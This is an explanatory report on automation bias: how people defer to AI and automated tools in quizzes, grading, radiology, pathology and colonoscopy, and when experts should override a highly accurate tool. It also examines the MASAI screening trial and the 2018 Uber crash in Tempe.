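| AI answer shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
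| The same, with a reminder of the stakes at each question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the only experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 out of 100 without the AI to 76 with it when no money was at stake. Putting money at stake made participants with the AI ask it a little less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without it. The researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but it didn't. Participants could win or lose at most 60 cents, so it is unknown whether larger sums would matter more.

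Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, the change cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and they could reasonably expect a computer to know more about films than they did. Several leading models often answered the same questions correctly, apart from the hardest. A person who hears a plausible answer from a source that is usually right has less reason to say "I don't know".

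The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. With no money at stake, people with the AI answered more questions but got 9 percent of them right, compared with 28 percent for people without it. People with the AI lost roughly two-thirds of the correct answers they would otherwise have given, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for a confident wrong one. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

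### Experts at their own work

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) collected studies of AI systems that help people analyse data. Among these, nine found automation bias and four did not. Ziadeh and Knoche think much of the disagreement arises because few people have anything at stake when the task is a question about films.

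Five of the studies that found it recruited crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay and gain by finishing quickly. They did things like predict whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant training but gave them work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic. In the remaining three, experts did a task that belonged to their job, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also had experts doing their own kind of work. (These groups add up to ten studies with bias and not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

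Ziadeh and Knoche explain this by the other participants' lack of incentive to review the advice properly. But experts also know more. A clinician who can reach a diagnosis from the patient's data can compare it with the AI's answer, while a crowd worker guessing about a stranger's future crimes has very little to compare. Many of the tasks in the studies that found bias were also predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present. The survey can't separate the effects of motivation, knowledge and type of task. The film experiments suggest that motivation is only part of the explanation, because money reduced reliance on the AI but came nowhere near removing its effect.

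Training may help as well. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a simulated task in which they identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. West Point teaches its students about AI and its use in war, but selection might also explain the difference, since the academy chooses its students and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, which is hardly long enough to get used to an aid that seldom fails. Bailey's participants kept getting worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience.

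## When an expert disagrees with a more accurate tool

An expert who checks a tool's output will sometimes reach a different answer and must then decide whether to override the tool. If the tool is correct 99.9 percent of the time and the expert 95 percent, the expert is usually wrong when they disagree.

Suppose each case has two possible answers, such as "fraud" and "no fraud", and the tool and the expert make mistakes independently of each other. The table shows what to expect in 100,000 cases.

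| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 94,905 | 4,995 |
| Tool wrong | 95 | 5 |

They disagree in 5,090 cases, and the tool is right in 4,995 of these, or 98 percent. If the tool is right with probability t and the expert with probability h, the general formula is

P(tool right | they disagree) = t(1 − h) / [t(1 − h) + (1 − t)h]

If an expert overrides the tool at every disagreement, accuracy falls from the tool's 99.9 percent to the expert's 95 percent. Tossing a coin at each disagreement would do better, at 97.45 percent. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows that a coin toss yields the average of the two accuracies, and that outperforming both the expert and the tool requires some information about how sure each is in each case.

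Overriding the tool can improve accuracy only a little but can reduce it a lot. Someone who always knew which answer to take would correct 95 of the tool's 100 errors. An expert who overrides the tool in half of those 95 cases improves on it only if they wrongly override it in fewer than 1 percent of the 4,995 disagreements where the tool is right.

Before anyone looks at the case, the odds are 999 to 1 that the tool is right. If an expert who is right 19 times for every mistake disagrees, the odds fall to about 53 to 1. An override is more likely right than wrong only if the expert is right more than 99.9 percent of the time when they feel as sure as they do in this case. The next table gives the chance that the tool is right when the two disagree.

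| Expert's accuracy in cases like this | Tool 90% accurate | Tool 99% accurate | Tool 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 32% | 84% | 98% |
| 99% | 8% | 50% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Few experts could know that their own judgement is 99.9 percent reliable. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,000 cases in which they felt as sure as they do when they disagree with the tool, and were never wrong.

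A lower standard makes sense when one mistake costs much more than the other, as in signal detection theory.

### Broken legs

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is hard to mistake, and it keeps nearly everyone at home, whatever their habits. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to matter in its data.

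Most reasons for overriding a tool are weaker than that. A client who seems evasive in an interview may be hiding something, but so many honest people seem evasive that this impression could never outweigh odds of 999 to 1. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones.

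When a tool is very accurate, an expert's override rate alone can show that the overrides introduce more errors than they remove. Suppose an expert overrides the 99.9 percent tool in 2 percent of cases, or 20 times per 1,000. On average, at most one of those overrides can correct an error, so at least 95 percent of them are wrong. Overrides must introduce more errors than they remove at any rate above 0.2 percent, and a manager can work this out without knowing the right answer in a single case.

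Real override rates can be far higher, though the tools are also far less accurate. Prison and probation staff in many places use scored questionnaires to predict who will reoffend, and may change the risk level if they disagree with it. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* looked at the records of 40,539 people assessed with a questionnaire from Ontario. Staff overrode the result in 15.4 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of these overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, which covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States, also found that overrides did not improve prediction.

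When a questionnaire closely related to Ontario's is used to compare a person who reoffends with one who doesn't, it ranks the reoffender as riskier only about three times in four. So staff had plenty of errors to find, and their changes still didn't help. But the Ontario overrides went mostly in one direction, which suggests that some staff were not simply trying to predict. They may have been guarding against the mistake they feared most, even if that harmed people who would not have reoffended.

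### When the odds are not 999 to 1

The tool is right in 98 percent of all disagreements, but the share can be much lower among difficult cases. The tool described at the start of the report gets all 990 routine cases in every 1,000 right, but only 9 of the 10 difficult ones. If the expert can recognise the difficult cases and is right in 95 percent of them, the tool is right in only 32 percent of the disagreements about them. An expert who overrides the tool only in those cases raises overall accuracy from 99.9 to 99.95 percent. This works only if the expert is better than the tool at the difficult cases. An expert who gets 80 percent of them right should still defer to the tool, which would be right in 69 percent of their disagreements.

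Whether the tool or the expert is more likely to be right also depends on the tool's answer, particularly when one answer is rare. Suppose both look for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. The tool is right about 99.9 percent of both the ill and the healthy, and the expert about 95 percent. Among ten million people, the expert will clear about 9,500 whom the tool flagged, and only 50 of those are ill. The expert will also flag about 499,000 people whom the tool cleared, of whom about one is ill. The tool is right in 98 percent of all disagreements, but the expert is right in 99.5 percent of those where the tool flagged the person. The expert therefore has good reason to doubt the tool's positive results but almost none to doubt its negative ones.

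Correlated errors have a less obvious effect. An expert and a tool often find the same cases difficult, for example because both work from the same blurred image. With error rates e₁ and e₂ and a correlation of ρ between the errors, Guo and colleagues give the chance that both are wrong as

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

At a correlation of 0.1, the tool is right in 99.5 percent of disagreements. At the other extreme, if the expert were right every time the tool was wrong, the tool would still be right in 98.0 percent. Correlation therefore hardly changes what to do in a disagreement. It matters much more when the two agree. With independent errors, the expert shares 5 of every 100 errors the tool makes, but at a correlation of 0.1 they share 74, and no disagreement draws attention to those. (The highest correlation possible with these two error rates is 0.14, at which the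 expert shares them all.)

The expert may also know things that the tool doesn't, such as a patient's history. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but an AI's predictions did not, on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

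Finally, the formula treats the expert's accuracy as fixed. That accuracy may fall if a good tool makes people try less hard, as Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found in an experiment with recruiters.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Researchers have compared people using AI, people alone and AI alone in hundreds of experiments, but none was designed around a tool that errs once in 1,000 cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people using AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

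When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Humans made the final decision in more than 95 percent of these systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Their best illustration is an experiment that kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

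| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 60% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 86% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes two possible answers and independent errors. On the same assumptions, the AI was right in 69 percent of the disagreements about hotel reviews, so people would have done better to follow it every time. With the birds, people would have been right 61 percent of the time if they had always kept their own answer, and they did much better by choosing case by case.

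Like the hotel reviewers, an expert working with a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time is less accurate than the tool. But the average accuracy in these experiments can hide rare, very serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people involved may be worthwhile even if they lower the average, provided they prevent some of those errors.

Better AI has not closed the gap so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each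 stage.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. That is plausible, since people then don't have to judge in each case whether the AI is right. But the review compared different experiments, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference.

People can also improve results when they make the final decision. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with recommendations from a conventional optimisation program. Some also had a language model that worked from the program's recommendations. Across three scenarios, people with the language model scored 0.534 on average, 10 percent more than the 0.484 scored by the better of two alternatives, people without the language model or the language model without people. Unlike someone answering a yes-or-no question, a person ordering stock can adjust a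 recommendation slightly without rejecting it.

Research on whether published social science can be reproduced had a less favourable result. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report that AI-assisted teams outperformed AI-led teams but not human-only ones. If people already do the work well, adding an AI may not improve it.

A statistical rule could also combine judgements collected separately from people and AI. If the tool is correct 99.9 percent of the time, a sensible rule would nearly always return the tool's answer.

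### Teachers and a wrong mark

People also fail to override a tool when they clearly should. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers reviewed a student who had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, while the others reviewed one who had one right and deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The researchers told half of the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI.

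When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair one by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the unadjusted difference is only 14 percent and the plausible range for the adjusted effect is 0.10 to 0.50 points.

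When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The teachers were about 1.8 points off with the AI label and 1.9 with the colleague's. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect in either direction, but a further test found that the label's effect differed between harsh and generous marks.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers defer more to a harsh machine mostly because of how able they think the grader is. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the grader's ability after they had given their marks. They also rated the AI as less able than a human colleague whether or not the mark was harsh, though the difference was smaller when it was. Teachers under 51, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology seemed to defer more to the AI's harsh marks, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to say much about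 who makes a good checker.

The label had a smaller effect than the wrong mark. Even teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark left, on average, almost half of the three-point error in place. Each teacher saw a single case and no record of the grader's accuracy, so the experiment can't show how a reputation for being right 99.9 percent of the time would affect them. Such a reputation would not have been a good reason to leave the mark alone, because the list of correct answers made the error plain.

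## Clinicians working with accurate AI

Unlike the Greek teachers, a radiologist reading a mammogram has no list of correct answers to consult, and can only weigh the AI's reading against their own. In experiments, clinicians often give up a correct judgement because an AI's answer contradicts it. But where the error rates of the AIs in these experiments are known, they were wrong hundreds of times as often as a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time, because researchers need errors to study.

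### Planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they thought came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, an accuracy of 70 percent.

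| Reader's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the harm but didn't prevent it. The gap between the columns may overstate that harm, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion.

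An AI that is wrong 12 times in 40 also does far more damage than one that is wrong once in 1,000. At the experiment's error rate, inexperienced readers would get 62 percent of mammograms right. If they reacted the same way to a tool that was 99.9 percent accurate, they would get 79.6 percent right, less than a tenth of a point below their score with a tool that never erred. The figure would still round to 79.6 percent if they trusted the tool so much that they caught none of its errors. But all of the harm would fall on one patient in 1,000, for whom it could be serious.

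An AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to mark a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. With the AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This study has the unaided comparison that the 2023 experiment lacks, but it is small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

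AI can mislead nurses even more badly. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, either without AI or with an AI's prediction of an emergency, its notes on the patient's vital signs, or both. When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse, mistaking emergencies for routine cases and vice versa. Nurses without AI handled many of these cases easily.

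Morey and colleagues think the participants were trying hard but could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong. The researchers do not state how often the AI was wrong. The two ranges come from the AI's best and worst predictions, so they can't be averaged into an overall effect.

### Advice from language models

Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. All of them had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group saw the model's suggestions unaltered, while the other saw suggestions with serious errors planted in half of the cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course wasn't enough to protect them. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no comparison group without the training.

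Good advice doesn't always help either. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. All could use conventional reference sources, and some could also use GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. The researchers planted no errors in its answers. The physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. (These are marks for the quality of the reasoning, so 92 percent is not an accuracy in the sense of this report.) The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of up to 8 points.

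Goh's team suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation. If the physicians did dismiss good suggestions, they made the opposite mistake to those in the planted-error trial, who accepted bad ones, and a more accurate model would not have helped them much.

Some of this may have little to do with AI. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The Greek teachers deferred somewhat more to the AI, but only when the mark was too harsh.

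### What 7 percent means in the pathology experiment

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI and the errors it actually made. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in pictures of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Participants assessed 20 pictures unaided and, at least two weeks later, did so again with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the pictures and made substantial errors on the others.

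With the AI, the average error in participants' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they could take their time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they had ten seconds per picture.

Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which the AI did harm by checking whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 cases, a participant who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side with it. The researchers report this as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent.

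The denominator is all 560 estimates that participants made with the AI, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had been wrong from the start. The chance that an expert gives in to wrong advice must therefore be higher than this figure, because there were fewer than 560 opportunities to do so. The figure also depends heavily on how often the AI errs. With a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time, it could not exceed 0.1 percent, even if users always followed the wrong advice.

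In another 29 cases, participants who had been wrong switched to the correct side with the AI. On this yes-or-no measure, following the AI lost nine more correct judgements than it gained, even though the average estimate improved. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. No group did the second round without the AI, so some of the 67 switches might have happened anyway, since people do not always give the same estimate twice. Practice could also account for part of the improvement in the average estimate.

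There were 19 harmful switches both with and without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make them worse. The estimates in these cases were wrong by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points without it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protected them from its errors but also meant they missed some of its good advice.

### Trials in breast and bowel screening

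A hospital may not know how often its AI is wrong. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Its accuracy works out at about 80 percent. Clinicians hadn't recognised how poor it was, probably because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

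The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest, with the program's help in spotting suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

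| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44 percent fewer readings to do. This is an impressive result. (Screening with AI had an accuracy of about 98.4 percent, lower than the 99.2 percent that clearing everybody would have achieved.)

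Some news reports, including Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, described a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers. The trial they covered doesn't establish a reduction, since its results are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers set out to show, and did show, that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse.

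It is also unclear how much the additional cancers matter. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. The groups were almost equal in size, but the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Doctors must have caught some of them early, while others might never have harmed the patient. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, but the researchers plan to study the next screening round. If the AI found cancers earlier, that round should find fewer.

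*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version used in the MASAI trial on past screening examinations. That version gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers found at screening and 45 percent of the interval cancers. At the first rate, about one in eight of the cancers that screening can find would go to a single reader.

The trial's design probably limited the damage from such errors. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI could not clear a woman alone. The AI was used to choose which mammograms would benefit most from a second reader, and people and AI tend to do better together when they divide the work this way. As a result, cancer was more common in the mammograms that two radiologists read, which may have helped because readers miss fewer cancers when they expect to find them. MASAI therefore shows that a screening programme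 can gain from a fallible AI, but the researchers are still studying how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong.

AI also helps in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, by marking possible growths on the doctor's screen. Researchers usually measure the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. In a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, this share was 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without it (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

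Results in routine practice are less consistent. Zhou's hospital tried such a program for three months, found no benefit and stopped using it. But in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for American veterans, the adenoma detection rate rose by 4 percentage points at hospitals that received the AI and fell slightly at the others, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

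### Losing skill through lack of practice

If an AI does most of the work, the people who supervise it may lose the skill they need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they still expect the operators to take over when the automation fails. Skills fade without practice, so operators who have only been watching will be rusty when they take over. They may also need more skill than usual, because automation tends to fail in unusual conditions.

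Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also warned that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run the process by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

A very accurate tool could leave doctors with almost no practice. A doctor who handles 20 cases a day sees about 5,000 a year. If the doctor worked only on the cases that a 99.9 percent accurate tool got wrong, they would have about five a year.

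A Polish study from 2025 gave the first direct evidence that AI might have this effect on doctors. Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). None of these examinations used AI, so its errors cannot have misled the doctors directly.

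The study was observational, and Zhou gives several reasons for caution. The patients in the two periods differed, and it is unclear whether chance alone decided who was examined without AI in the second. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, but this difference does not help to explain the result because it should have raised the share.

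The fall may also matter less than it seems. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience and seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have looked less carefully once they were used to the AI marking things for them. An earlier study supports this explanation, as it found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on.

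Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
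| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any temporary lapse in their attention could have passed. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps. The experienced doctors in that study had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. Even for them, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

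*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), a three-year study at a Japanese centre, also found no decline. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half in rooms with AI and half in rooms without. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved further, and the others stayed about the same. Here too, the doctors may have improved with time for reasons unrelated to the AI.

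*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors in the study found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. The difference in cancers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the patients were not randomly assigned, and those with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI. In 22 randomised trials with more than 19,000 patients, however, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 11.5 percent without it, according to Zhou.

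None of these studies fully tests Bainbridge's argument, which was about operators who had stopped doing the work altogether. The doctors in Poland, Norway and Japan still guided the camera and examined the bowel themselves, even when the AI was on.

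## Errors of trusted systems in cars, courts and law offices

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman while its operator, whose job was mostly to watch the road, was looking at her phone. Failures like this show how an error can get past the people who should catch it. But they become public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often errors get through or whether a less reliable system would have done less harm.

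### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe at night when a car controlled by an automated driving system hit her at 39 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

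The system's reliability depends on what counts as a failure. Counting only the death, the failure rate was 0.002 percent per trip, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. By the rule of three, that many trips without a crash can rule out only crash rates above about 4 percent.

But these records cover the software and its operators together, and the operators often had to step in. Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, according to New York Times figures reported by 12 News. Waymo's cars went about 5,600 miles between interventions in California, though the roads may have differed.

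Uber's operators had to watch the road, keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other. When Uber's system detected an emergency, it delayed its response by one second to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over.

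| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision and holds back its response |
| about 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
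| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict her path.

Vasquez was streaming a television show and looked down towards her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She could respond quickly when warned of a failure, but the system gave no warning of the fatal one until it was too late. Participants in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues likewise overlooked an automated system's misses more often than its false alarms.

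The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not done enough to control this risk. That explanation is plausible, but nobody knows how often she would have looked at her phone in an ordinary car, or in a test car that failed more often. Other operators also broke Uber's phone rule. The company caught 18 operators doing so in roughly the ten months to February 2018, although supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

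### Who was to blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. The agency's chairman emphasized the company's role more, calling the crash "the last link of a long chain" of its decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

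Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, thinks it is wrong to judge someone supervising an automated car by the standards of an ordinary driver. In *Death By Uber 3*, he cites a simulator study in which a car emerged from the side of the road. People driving by hand took about 0.9 seconds to respond, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4 seconds.

In Tempe, a supervisor who took 2.4 seconds to react, like those in the simulator, might barely have stopped in time, and would otherwise have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a curve 243 feet from the crash site. That limit seems cautious, because the car needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 miles per hour, which leaves about 2.6 seconds to begin braking.

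Green argues more convincingly that it is easier to change a job than human nature. Vasquez broke a rule she knew, but Uber relied almost entirely on her attention to protect against a failure of its software. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its standard emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real braking system might have done somewhat worse.

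Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away.

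### Drivers of partly automated cars

Many ordinary cars can now steer and control their speed, but the driver still has to keep watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, to compare this kind of driving with driving by hand.

| Outcome | Change with partial automation, in standard deviations | Signs of publication bias |
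|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road and other relevant areas | 0.51 more | no |
| Doing other things, all studies | 0.28 more | yes |
| Doing other things, in simulators | 0.76 more | not tested separately |
| Doing other things, on real roads | 0.11 more (not significant) | not tested separately |
| Mental workload | no significant difference | yes |

There is fairly good evidence that drivers look away from the road more when using automation. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, where drivers may be checking on the automation, but glances to other places off the road also increased. The evidence that drivers do other things more is much weaker, because the effect comes mainly from three simulator samples. In nearly all the studies, an experimenter sat in the car, which would discourage most people from activities such as watching television.

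Experience with automation may make drivers more distracted. In two of the studies, only drivers who were used to the automation did more side tasks with it than without it. But in the one study that let drivers choose when to switch it on, they did fewer side tasks than when researchers told them to use it. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look for distractions to keep from getting bored, which could also explain why their overall workload stays the same.

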